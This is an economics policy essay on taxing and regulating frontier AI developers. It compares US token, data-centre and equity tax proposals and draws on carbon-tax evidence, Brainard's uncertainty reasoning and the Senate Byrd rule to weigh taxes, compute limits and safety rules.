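A second instrument may add much less than this suggests. David Popp's *R&D Subsidies and Climate Policy* (2006) used a model of the world economy and climate in which a carbon tax alone achieved 95 per cent of the benefit of the best combination of tax and research subsidy, and the subsidy alone achieved 11 per cent. Both studies find that pricing the harm is much better than only paying for research. They differ over whether a research subsidy adds much once that price exists, which depends on how easily competitors copy discoveries and on whether subsidised research draws scientists away from other useful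 work.

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion, Leonardo Bursztyn and David Hemous, 2012) gives research a larger role. In its model, scientists choose whether to improve clean or dirty technology, and they prefer whichever is already more advanced because improving it is more profitable. Without intervention, dirty technology keeps its lead and eventually causes an environmental disaster. The best policy combines a carbon tax to reduce pollution with a research subsidy to redirect scientists. If clean and dirty energy are close enough substitutes, the subsidy can be temporary, because clean technology will attract scientists without it once it has caught up.

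Aghion, Hemous and Reinhilde Veugelers used an early version of this model in *No Green Growth Without Innovation* (2009). If a government relied on a carbon price alone, the price would have to be about 15 times as high in the first five years as under a policy that combined it with research subsidies, because it would have to redirect research as well as reduce pollution. If the government relied on research subsidies alone, they would have to be about 115 per cent higher over the first ten years than under the combined policy.

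These results apply only partly to AI. Wind power can replace coal power, but safety research does not produce a substitute for a capable model. Safety and capability work are closer to complements, since people want systems that are both capable and safe. In that case, a temporary subsidy would not be enough. Acemoglu and colleagues found that when clean and dirty inputs are complements, the only way to avoid disaster is to stop long-run growth. A developer could keep building more capable models without disaster only if safety research made each new generation safe enough to offset its greater capability.

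### National taxes under a European cap

The EU's carbon market fixes the total number of allowances, so an extra national policy can move emissions instead of reducing them. Britain, then a member, began charging power stations an additional carbon tax in 2013 and raised it to about £18 a tonne by 2015. Coal's share of British electricity fell from about 40 per cent in 2012 to 5 per cent in 2018, and the tax was one of the main reasons. British power stations then needed fewer allowances, and factories and power stations elsewhere could use the rest, which economists call the waterbed effect.

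Norway's offshore tax has the same weakness, since the EU market covers about 95 per cent of the sector's emissions. International Tax Review's *Norway doubles carbon tax on oil industry* reported that the industry worried a higher national tax would undermine the EU system. Under a fixed cap, the fall of 4.1 million tonnes in the sector's emissions since 2015 would have let others in the market emit about 4 million tonnes more. Norway has since exempted most other industrial installations in the EU market from its own tax, according to Carbon Pulse's *Norway to exempt EU ETS-regulated industry from domestic CO2 tax* (2026).

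For the oil industry, Norway instead sets a target for the carbon tax and the allowance price combined. Parliament has adopted a target of about NOK 2,400 per tonne for 2030, in 2025 prices. The tax would have to be NOK 1,500 if an allowance cost 900, but only 1,000 if it cost 1,400. Companies can therefore plan on the total even though the market sets the allowance price.

The EU partly fixed the waterbed effect with a reform agreed in 2018. From 2019, in each year when the surplus of unused allowances exceeded 833 million, it withheld allowances equal to 24 per cent of the surplus from auction and put them in a reserve. From 2023, it cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain level.

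Suppose a national tax cuts emissions by a million tonnes and the unused allowances join the surplus. The EU will have withheld an extra 240,000 allowances after one year and about 750,000 after five. If it cancels those 750,000, total emissions fall by about three-quarters of the national cut. Grischa Perino, an economist who analysed the rules in 2018, described this effect as temporary, because the EU stops withholding allowances once the surplus is small enough.

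The reform can also increase total emissions. Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed in 2021 that this may happen when a cut is announced many years ahead. Companies expect allowances to be cheaper in future, so they save fewer and emit more today. That shrinks the surplus, so the EU cancels fewer allowances. With a cap on AI compute, a similar reserve could stop rivals from using all the allowances that a cautious developer left unused. The reserve would work best for restraint that began immediately.

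### Where the comparison with AI fails

A carbon tax has a much better measure of harm than an AI tax could, even though few companies measure their emissions continuously. Statistics Norway mostly calculates emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of fuel burned, by a standard emission factor. The method works because the chemistry hardly changes, and the estimated uncertainty in Norway's total greenhouse emissions is 3 per cent. Officials could likewise count an AI developer's chips, but they have no factor for converting compute into a probability of catastrophe.

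A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same harm whoever emits it, and the harm builds up gradually. A government that misses its emissions target one year can cut more the next, but it could not make up for a catastrophic AI accident that way.

Offshore safety is a closer parallel, because major accidents are rare there too. Norwegian regulators learn from leaks, damaged equipment and dozens of near misses each year, and they know a good deal about how these turn into disasters. Regulators could learn from AI incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face in a similar way if developers had to report them. But researchers do not yet know which small failures in AI systems are early signs of large ones.

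Norway also has more power over oil companies than most governments have over AI developers. It owns the petroleum, and a company that refuses its terms cannot take the field elsewhere. The company can still invest its money in another country, which is one reason Norway tries to keep its tax neutral. An AI developer can move its training as well as its money. If Norway refuses a drilling licence, the oil stays under the seabed until a later government allows drilling, but if a country refuses to allow a training run, a rival may complete it a few months later.

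## Do the AI taxes proposed so far match their stated aims?

Faivre and Cen describe three purposes for an AI tax: correcting harmful activity, redistributing gains and costs, and paying for oversight. Each suits a different tax base. A corrective tax should fall on something close to the harmful act. A redistributive tax can fall on profits or revenue, because those show where the gains have gone. A tax that pays for oversight can fall on the activities that require it, such as frontier training runs or high-risk uses.

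The table applies this test to the main proposals, most of them American. The last three columns are estimates based on the models in the earlier sections, not claims by the sponsors. None of these proposals has become law.

| Proposal | What it falls on | Stated aims | Rent it would take | Effect on the race | Effect on safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative Greg Casar's token tax (bill) | AI companies' token sales or AI revenue | Pay for public jobs and slow job losses | A little | Very slightly slower | None |
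| Senator Brian Schatz's excise (draft) | AI companies' revenue | Help states and cities hire people who lose their jobs | Depends on the rates | Slower if the rates are high | None, or slightly lower |
| Dario Amodei's token tax (suggestion) | Revenue from the use of AI models | Redistribute gains | A little | Very slightly slower | None |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's wealth fund (bill) | Half of large AI companies' shares | Share the wealth and let the public block or slow harmful developments | About half | Probably much slower | Higher if the public's directors press for it |
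| Senator Elizabeth Warren's excise (article) | Data centres' energy use | Pay for health care, jobs and education | A little, whatever the profits | Slightly slower | None, or slightly lower |
| Senator Ron Wyden's excise (draft) | Data centres' receipts | Make data centres pay for disruption and help displaced workers | Depends on the rate | Slower if the rate is high | Slightly lower |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund (plan) | Contributions from technology companies | Support workers, infrastructure and the environment | Depends on the formula | Depends on the formula | None |
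| The Windfall Clause (2020) | A voluntary share of enormous profits | Spread the benefits of AI | A lot, but only if profits become enormous | Little | None |

Only Sanders mentions slowing AI down as an aim, and none of the eight would charge a careful developer less than a careless one.

### Token taxes and jobs

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* on 6 August, and the House sent it to two committees (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), a large AI company would owe 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise if unemployment went above 5 per cent. The money would pay for jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

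Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should both slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. Revenue is a reasonable base for funding the programme, but the tax would do little to slow job losses.

Casar's office argues in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) that the bill's 3 per cent tax would help to cancel out the tax break for automation. An employer that replaces a worker earning $60,000 a year with AI services costing $20,000 saves $40,000, plus $4,590 in payroll taxes, which American employers pay at 7.65 per cent. Even if the AI company passed on the whole 3 per cent, the employer would pay only $600 more. Cancelling the payroll tax saving would take a rate of about 23 per cent, and the employer would still save $40,000.

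The tax would also raise little from each lost job. At $600 per replaced worker, it would take about 83 replaced workers to fund one $50,000 public job. In practice the programme would rely on revenue from AI that replaces nobody. That makes it easier to fund, but it also means a hospital using AI to help its nurses would pay the same rate as a company using it to dismiss staff.

The bill targets the harm more directly in its treatment of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The company using the model would pay the tax, and only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. This makes it a better corrective tax, but it would be harder to enforce because a company can usually give several reasons for dismissing staff.

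Linking the tax rate to unemployment suits the jobs programme, which would grow when more people needed work. The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, points out that the tax will raise little if predictions of mass job losses are wrong. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the unemployment measure also counts people who have given up looking for work. This measure would rise in any recession, whether or not AI had caused the recession.

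The link between the tax rate and unemployment has nothing to do with the dangers of AI. If several developers were rushing to release untested models while unemployment was low, the tax would stay at its lowest rate. It also would not apply to training runs. In the contest between two developers, a 3 per cent tax on the winner's revenue cuts spending on the race by only 3 per cent.

Schatz's version might slow the race more. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he was preparing a "progressive non-deductible excise tax" on AI companies' revenue. At a 10 per cent rate, this tax would cost a profitable company the full 10 per cent, whereas a deductible tax would cost it 7.9 per cent after the American corporate tax. If the rates rose with revenue, the winner of a race would also pay the highest rate, which would make winning less valuable. Schatz's stated concern is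 jobs, so any slowing would be a side effect.

Amodei suggested a token tax in May 2025, when he told Axios that perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution. Revenue is a suitable tax base if redistribution is the only aim. He has since supported other ways to share the gains, writing in June 2026 that governments could finance a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). To slow the race, he proposes waiting periods, outside evaluators and limits on capability. Using separate instruments for these two aims is consistent with Tinbergen's rule.

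The Institute for Public Policy Research, a centre-left British think tank, has proposed a token tax and a tax on unearned rents. Both are ways to raise revenue, and neither would tax companies for rushing AI development.

### Half the shares in every large AI company

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, would take shares instead of money. A company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would have to issue enough new shares to the government for the public to own half of it. The bill covers chips and data centres as well as models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would reach the rents of chip companies, which a tax on developers alone would miss.

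Sanders described the tax as "one-time", according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*, but under the bill, a company that issued more shares would have to give the government an equal number each time. This could slow the AI race considerably.

Suppose the developer spends $10 billion on a model and earns $14 billion. If it pays for the model out of its own revenue, the public bears half the cost because it owns half the company. The private shareholders give up $5 billion and receive $7 billion, as they would under a 50 per cent cash-flow tax. If the developer instead sells new shares to raise the money, the private shareholders put in the full $10 billion. The government receives matching shares free, so it still takes half the earnings. The private shareholders as a group get back $7 billion and lose $3 billion.

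OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet make a profit and have relied on selling shares. They could borrow without issuing shares, but lenders are wary of companies that lose money. The rule would also cover shares that companies give to their staff, which make up a large part of AI researchers' pay. The bill would also separate AI businesses from all others within 90 days, so Google and Meta would lose the advantage of paying for training with advertising profits.

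Sanders emphasises a different way of slowing AI. In his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he says the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". A seven-person commission would vote the public's shares and choose directors for each company. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The directors it chose could put these goals ahead of profit without breaking their legal duties to shareholders.

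These directors could press a company to spend more on safety, and half the votes would normally be enough to block a plan. Slowing a race is harder because the commission would need to slow all the companies together, and the bill forbids it to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "coordinates, or has the effect of coordinating," how they compete. A court might allow the commission to demand the same safety tests at every company, but an agreement to delay the next generation of models by six months looks much more like coordination.

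The ban sensibly prevents an owner of half of every AI company from making them all raise their prices. But it also removes the power that a government would most need to counter the racing externality. Congress could solve this by keeping the ban and giving a safety regulator the power to set a common pace.

The fund's financial aim could also conflict with its safety aim. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would start with $7 trillion, and that 5 per cent of this a year, or $350 billion, would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The bill would not require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. Private shareholders would receive the same dividend on each share, so the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year in total. Sanders conceded that many AI companies are not profitable. A commission under pressure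 to deliver those payments would find it harder to vote for a delay.

### Taxes on data centres

In *Time* magazine in May 2026, Warren proposed an excise tax on data centres' energy use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reports that she wants to use AI taxes to pay for health care, education and a job for everyone who needs one. By Faivre and Cen's test, her tax base suits a different aim, because energy use shows how much a data centre strains the grid but is a poor measure of its profits. A centre that runs a very profitable model would owe the same per unit of electricity as one that stores family photographs. If chips became more efficient, tax revenue could fall while profits rose.

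An energy tax, unlike a token tax, reaches training runs, but it is a weak way to slow them because electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Suppose a chip costs $30,000, lasts five years and uses one kilowatt all the time. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $3,500. A tax of 2 cents per kilowatt-hour would add less than $900, or 2.6 per cent, to the total cost. Raising the total cost by 50 per cent, the size of the levy that cut race spending from 60 to 40 in the contest, would take a tax of about 38 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly five times the price of the electricity.

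Virginia's lawmakers have gone further than Congress by approving what Faivre and Cen think is the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts from data centre services rather than energy use, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The rate is undecided, but the largest cloud companies would pay more, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a rate of 10 per cent. A tax on receipts is a reasonable way to raise money, but developers could avoid it by training in their own data centres, unless the law assigned a taxable value to that use.

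The draft would also stop companies from deducting the full cost of data centre equipment in the first year, which American law calls bonus depreciation. This would move the profit tax further from the neutral design. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, waiting a year for the deduction would raise the return a one-year project needs from 15 to 19 per cent. The change would slow spending on equipment but not on researchers, and would matter less to developers with no profits to deduct from. The draft would also withdraw the research credit from data centre investments. Safety researchers need compute too, so a government that wanted more of their work would have to replace that support.

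Senator Mark Warner's narrower plan would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres and raise an estimated $29.9 billion over ten years. Data centres could keep the tax break if they earned a high enough green building rating. A safety-conditional levy would work in much the same way, with a safety standard in place of the building rating. Green building ratings are much better established than any test of AI safety, which may be why this kind of condition has been tied to them first.

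Opponents of these taxes often argue that they would slow AI development. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that if America taxes AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". His objection is stronger against taxes on data centres than against token taxes, which governments can charge based on where the customer is.

### Contributions and windfalls

Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would collect contributions from technology companies to support workers, infrastructure and environmental work. Its effect on developers would depend on how the government calculated each contribution. A fixed sum would leave their choices largely unchanged, while a share of revenue would work like a small revenue tax. If companies could decide how much to give, each would have a reason to give little and rely on its rivals' contributions.

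In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits, such as profits above 1 per cent of the world's economic output. That threshold would now be more than $1 trillion a year, far more than any company earns. Profits are a suitable base for sharing gains, and companies may find the promise easy to make while such profits seem remote. But at that threshold, the clause would collect nothing from a company that earned $100 billion a year.

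The clause might slow a race if investors were spending mainly in the hope of trillion-dollar profits. It would not slow a race for ordinary customers, in which companies could be just as careless.

### Options that deal with racing or safety

In October 2026, the Brookings Institution published a review of AI taxes by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur. Ramzanali's *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments: ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation, and five general reforms. Ramzanali directs AI policy at a Vanderbilt University research centre and supports Casar's bill.

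None of the 34 options has a name that refers to safety, testing or the pace of development. Ramzanali's stated purposes include raising revenue, making data centres pay for the costs they impose, discouraging layoffs and checking corporate power. Of his purposes, discouraging "speculative investment" comes closest to addressing racing.

Several of the options would affect the race anyway, including the taxes on AI revenue and tokens and the twelve options on data centres and chips. Judging by their names, none of the options seems to include a lower rate for safer developers, though a government could add one to almost any of them.

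Members of Congress who want safer AI have mostly turned to regulation rather than taxes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk management plan.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan for federal charters, which was published in October 2026 and is not yet a bill, uses a charge for the third of Faivre and Cen's purposes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies would need a licence to operate and federal approval before releasing high-risk systems, and their licence fees would pay for the new regulator. The fees would not need to change anyone's behaviour, because the testing rules would do that.

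### Prospects in the new Congress

Bills that have not passed before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so Casar and Sanders would have to reintroduce theirs. The bills' chances have improved a little. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the November elections gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats would still need Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Trump has said he likes the idea of the public owning part of AI companies, but that falls far short of supporting a tax of half their shares.

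Taxes on data centres look more likely. Wyden is due to become chairman of the Senate's tax-writing committee, and some Republicans also want to cut data centres' tax breaks. Akin expects parts of his draft to be easier to pass than the whole, especially those that remove existing tax breaks. Removing these tax breaks would raise revenue and make new data centres more expensive, but would not require developers to test their models or wait before releasing them.

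## When would one or two instruments be enough?

Tinbergen's rule requires at least as many instruments as targets, so an opponent of three instruments can argue that one of the three problems does not exist, or that one is so much worse than the others that the others can wait. A government might also accept that all three problems are real but lack the staff, votes or international reach to run three instruments.

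### If competition does more good than harm

President Trump rejects the idea that the AI race needs slowing. He said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he called the industry's warnings "a hoax" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). An executive order he signed in June lets companies decide whether the government reviews their new models. A Justice Department memo asks a new task force to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" (Bracewell, 2026, *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

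Suppose the next generation of AI would bring benefits worth $500 billion a year. A six-month delay would then cost $250 billion. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than 2.5 percentage points. Suppose the delay also raises the chance that a hostile country takes the lead by 5 points, and that this would cost $5 trillion. The delay then has to cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 5 points. Nobody can measure these quantities, and most disagreement about pacing is about how large they are. Trump evidently thinks the reduction in risk would be close to zero, while Amodei thinks a year or two could make a great difference.

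The administration has sometimes treated the danger as real. In June 2026 it banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because the United States has no AI safety law. Officials also disagree about how strict to be, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*.

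David Sacks, who chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can slow down without government help. In a post that appears in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he says they have a duopoly at the frontier and should stop pretending they need permission. He has a point, since two companies can agree on a pace more easily than ten.

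But two close rivals are enough for a race. In the earlier example, a developer gained by skipping safety tests because it took business from rivals, which it could do with one rival as well as with three. Sacks suggests that the two companies agree not to build superintelligence, yet he also opposes suspending antitrust law for them. Felstead warned that a coordinated pause might be illegal without such relief. Amodei, quoted in The Straits Times, answers that regulating every American frontier company also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

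### If customers and courts already make developers careful

Sacks also argues that developers need little encouragement to invest in safety. He writes that they face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers already punish models that behave unpredictably. He told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* gives some support for his view of the market. It quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that Meta is rapidly increasing the share of its effort that goes into making models do what people intend.

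Liability should work well for accidents whose damages the developer can afford to pay. If a faulty model did $5 billion of damage and courts could trace the harm, a company worth hundreds of billions could pay in full and would have reason to prevent it. But liability does not cover the two gaps described earlier, which are accidents that would bankrupt the developer and research that rivals can copy. In Tsoy's model, customers also reward only part of the value of safety work.

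Liability is itself a policy instrument, which governments can strengthen or weaken. The EU's strict liability rules, under which a victim need not prove the maker was careless, start on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The United States may be moving the other way. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, write that the White House urged federal agencies on 12 November to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents. Their article is a polemic, and the White House presented the change as an update of old rules. If their account is accurate, the administration is weakening the safeguard that its own adviser recommends.

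### If the danger is extreme

Some people accept all three problems but think one makes the others trivial. They argue that if an uncontrolled AI could kill millions of people, no amount of tax revenue would make up for it, so the government should impose a binding limit on development first and think about money later.

This is a good argument about what to do first, but a limit on development does not prevent a government from taxing profits as well. The limit may even raise money if the government auctions allowances, though a complete ban would raise nothing. In the earlier example with a cap of 70 units of compute, an allowance for one unit is worth 50 when business prospects are good and 10 when they are poor, so an auction would raise 3,500 or 700. A government that only wanted to raise at least 700 would need no other tax, but one that needed a steady income would.

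A limit can also encourage safety spending. Amodei's preferred rule, which ties more capable models to matching improvements in safety, would give developers a strong reason to pay for safety work and would slow the race whenever that work took time. One instrument could serve both targets because both are minimum standards. But a developer that gamed the safety test would escape both controls.

### When nobody knows how well an instrument works

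In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy* (1967), the economist William Brainard studied how a government should act when it is unsure what its policies will do. His reasoning implies that such a government should usually do less than it would if it were certain and spread its effort over several instruments.

The racing tax from the first section, tax B, shows why. The government wants a 20-unit cut in racing, and each point of the tax produces a cut of 1 unit on average. The true effect might be larger or smaller, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the rate is P and the government judges a policy by its average squared miss, as Theil suggested, the miss is

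(20 − P)² + 0.25P²

The first term is the average shortfall, and the second is the uncertainty, which grows with the rate. At 20 points, the cut is right on average, but the squared miss is 100. The best rate is 16 points, where the squared miss is 80. The government accepts a cut that is too small on average because a higher rate would make the result less predictable. Uncertainty about how fast the race would have gone without the tax is not a reason to set a lower rate, because it is the same at every rate.

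A second instrument, such as a waiting period, could be just as effective and just as unpredictable as the first, but for unrelated reasons. If both are used, one will sometimes do worse than expected while the other does better, as with two investments.

| Instruments used | Best settings (points) | Average cut in racing (goal: 20) | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax B only | 16 | 16 | 80 |
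| Tax B and an equally good instrument | 8.9 each | 17.8 | 44 |
| Tax B and an instrument that is half as effective but just as unpredictable | 13.3 and 6.7 | 16.7 | 67 |
| Three equally good instruments | 6.2 each | 18.5 | 31 |

Even the inferior instrument helps when the government is unsure of each policy's effects. If it knew every effect exactly, tax B at 20 points would be enough to hit the target, and the extra instruments would add nothing. Since hardly anyone has measured how frontier developers respond to any policy, Brainard's argument suggests that three instruments might be too few.

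The benefit of adding a second instrument depends on the two failing for different reasons. A compute tax and a compute cap both rely on officials finding the chips, so a developer with a hidden data centre could evade both. A compute tax and a safety test are a better pair, because moving chips abroad would not help a developer pass the test.

Brainard's case for caution also weakens when falling short is worse than going too far. Suppose each point of tax B cuts racing by either 0.5 or 1.5 units, with equal probability, and the government counts a shortfall nine times as heavily as an excess. The best rate is then about 27 points, compared with 20 if the government were certain of the tax's effect. People who fear a catastrophe can therefore accept Brainard's reasoning and still want a strict limit.

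*Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* extends the analysis over time and finds that governments should adjust their policies gradually. For AI, that might mean starting with a low levy and raising it as officials learn how developers respond. Gradual adjustment is less attractive if a single mistake could be irreversible.

### The cost of several instruments

Each added instrument improves accuracy less than the one before but costs about as much to run. Measurement is often the largest expense. Faivre and Cen point out that even metered electricity is hard to divide between AI and other uses. Electricity that powers a search engine might count as AI use, since the search results can later become training data. Governments also struggle to compete with companies for staff who understand such questions.

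The administrative work could grow quickly with the options on Ramzanali's list. Data centre operators would pay some of the taxes, and chip importers, data brokers, AI companies or employers would pay others. Three taxes on different groups would need three sets of definitions and audits. A government can save money by choosing instruments that share a measurement, but a single error in that measurement then affects them all, which loses some of the benefit Brainard described.

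Every instrument also gives companies another exemption to lobby for. Mayer Brown's summary of data centre proposals includes several such provisions. Senator Warner's plan has an exception for green buildings, and other bills would end tax breaks for data centres in Opportunity Zones, which are poorer areas where investors get tax advantages. Senator Bernie Moreno would tax data centres by the value of the incentives that states and cities give them, so every local deal would affect how much federal tax they owe.

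A single tax could attract as much lobbying as three smaller ones, or more. Exempting $1 billion of profit saves a company $600 million under one tax of 60 per cent, but $200 million under one of three taxes of 20 per cent. If the government relied on the single tax to raise revenue, control the pace of AI development and promote safety, one successful lobbying campaign could damage all three.

### What a simple majority can pass

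In the United States, a tax can pass through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. This gives lawmakers a practical reason to put every aim into a tax, since most other bills need 60 votes and Democrats will have 56 in the new Congress. The president must still sign a reconciliation bill, so this route is of limited use while Trump opposes regulation, but it will matter under any president who wants AI legislation.

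The Byrd rule limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that the Senate adopted the rule after Senator Robert Byrd complained in 1985 that one such bill included 122 unrelated items. A senator can object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other effects. If the presiding officer agrees, usually on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian, the Senate drops the provision and keeps the rest of the bill. Overriding the rule takes 60 votes.

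A large effect on the budget does not by itself qualify a measure for budget reconciliation. In 2015, Republicans wanted to repeal the requirement that most Americans have health insurance. The Senate parliamentarian advised that the change was mainly social policy, although repealing it together with a similar rule for employers would have saved about $147 billion over ten years. The Senate instead kept the requirement and cut the tax penalty for breaking it to zero, which the parliamentarian allowed.

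Gould (2024), in *The Senate's Shadow Doctrine*, studied published advice from the parliamentarian's office, interviewed Senate staff, and found that the office is more likely to accept provisions that affect the budget directly and less likely to accept those that impose requirements on private parties or target particular organisations. The table applies these principles to AI policies. Its entries are predictions, since small differences in wording can change the result.

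| Policy | Likely result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rent tax on all large companies | Allowed | It directly raises revenue |
| Rent tax written to cover only two or three AI developers | Doubtful | It targets particular companies |
| Compute tax | Probably allowed | It raises revenue, though it also changes behaviour |
| Tax credit for safety research | Probably allowed | It changes revenue, but another provision may have to cover its cost in later years |
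| Charge for skipping safety tests | Doubtful | It would raise very little if it worked |
| Compute cap, waiting period or required safety test | Probably dropped | It imposes a requirement on private companies |

The better a corrective tax works, the less revenue it raises, which makes it harder to defend under the Byrd rule. Lawmakers who rely on reconciliation will therefore find it easiest to pass the taxes that do least to slow a race.

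Lawmakers can sometimes attach a policy to money. In 2025, the House wanted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate version made compliance a condition of receiving money from a $42.45 billion broadband programme, and the parliamentarian accepted it, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). But senators disliked the policy itself and voted 99 to 1 to remove it, as Inside Privacy reports in *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. Lawmakers could similarly promote safety, for example by giving full tax relief on data centre equipment only to developers that pass an outside audit. The relief would have to be valuable enough to change a developer's plans.

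### National taxes in an international race

A tax normally applies within one country, but the developers racing each other may be in different countries. In the contest for a market worth 100, suppose one developer is at home, the other is abroad, and both care only about money.

| Policy | Home developer's spending | Foreign developer's spending | Home developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
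| No policy | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 50% levy on race spending at home only | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| 50% levy in both countries | 16.7 | 16.7 | 50% |
| 50% cash-flow tax at home only | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The home levy slows the race, cutting total spending from 50 to 40, but it gives the foreign developer an advantage. Each government might prefer that both impose the levy, but each would like the other to go first. The cash-flow tax changes neither the spending nor the odds of winning, so a country can adopt it alone. A safety subsidy also works without an agreement, because foreign developers can use published methods to make their own systems safer.

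A country that controls an essential input can affect its rivals' costs. In November 2026 the Trump administration introduced new limits on remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*. If such limits raised a foreign developer's costs by half, they would have the same effect on its spending as a 50 per cent levy. The government could then impose a levy at home without giving up its lead, at least until the foreign developer learned to use fewer chips. Trump has also threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build AI data centres abroad. He gave no details, but such a tax might stop companies from moving abroad to avoid a domestic levy.

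Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement to slow down. But Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September that AI needs safety measures, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026), however, contrasts Xi's position with Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is". An agreement on measures such as testing would be easier to reach than one on pace, because neither side would have to give up its position in the race.

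### Which two to keep

If a government can have only two instruments, it should usually give up the special tax on AI profits, because it can raise money in other ways. If a dollar from ordinary taxes costs society $1.25, replacing $20 billion a year from a neutral rent tax would cost an extra $5 billion a year. Cutting the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by half a percentage point would be worth that much, so a limit on development that cut it by more would justify the expense, provided the gain also covered the cost of delay. Someone who thinks the risk is much smaller would reasonably keep the tax instead.

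The best pair also depends on what regulators can measure and what a legislature will pass.

| Assumption | Instruments to keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators can test safety reliably and can stop unsafe development | Approval rule tied to safety, and a rent tax | Developers still lack a reason to do research that rivals can copy |
| The danger is severe but safety tests are unreliable | Fixed limit on compute, and public money for safety research | Revenue is uncertain, and the limit becomes less effective as training improves |
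| Developers earn little or no rent | Limit on development, and public money for safety research | A rent tax introduced later may look like a broken promise to investors |
| No limit on development can pass | Rent tax, and public money for safety research | Nothing controls the pace, and cheaper safety methods may encourage riskier systems |
| Competition does no harm on balance, and courts make developers pay for accidents | Rent tax, and public money for safety research | Developers ignore harm too large for them to pay for |

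The first pair comes closest to covering all three targets, since the approval rule affects both pace and safety, but it needs the most capable regulator. A government that doubts its own tests should choose the second pair, because officials can count chips without having to evaluate models.

In the United States, the fourth pair would be the easiest to fit into a reconciliation bill. It would be safer alongside strong liability, for the reasons given earlier, but such a bill probably could not create new liability rules. Controlling the pace would still depend on chip export rules and on voluntary commitments such as the September accord. iDNES.cz reports that an independent committee is due to meet under the accord by 31 January 2027 to assess whether the companies are keeping their promises.
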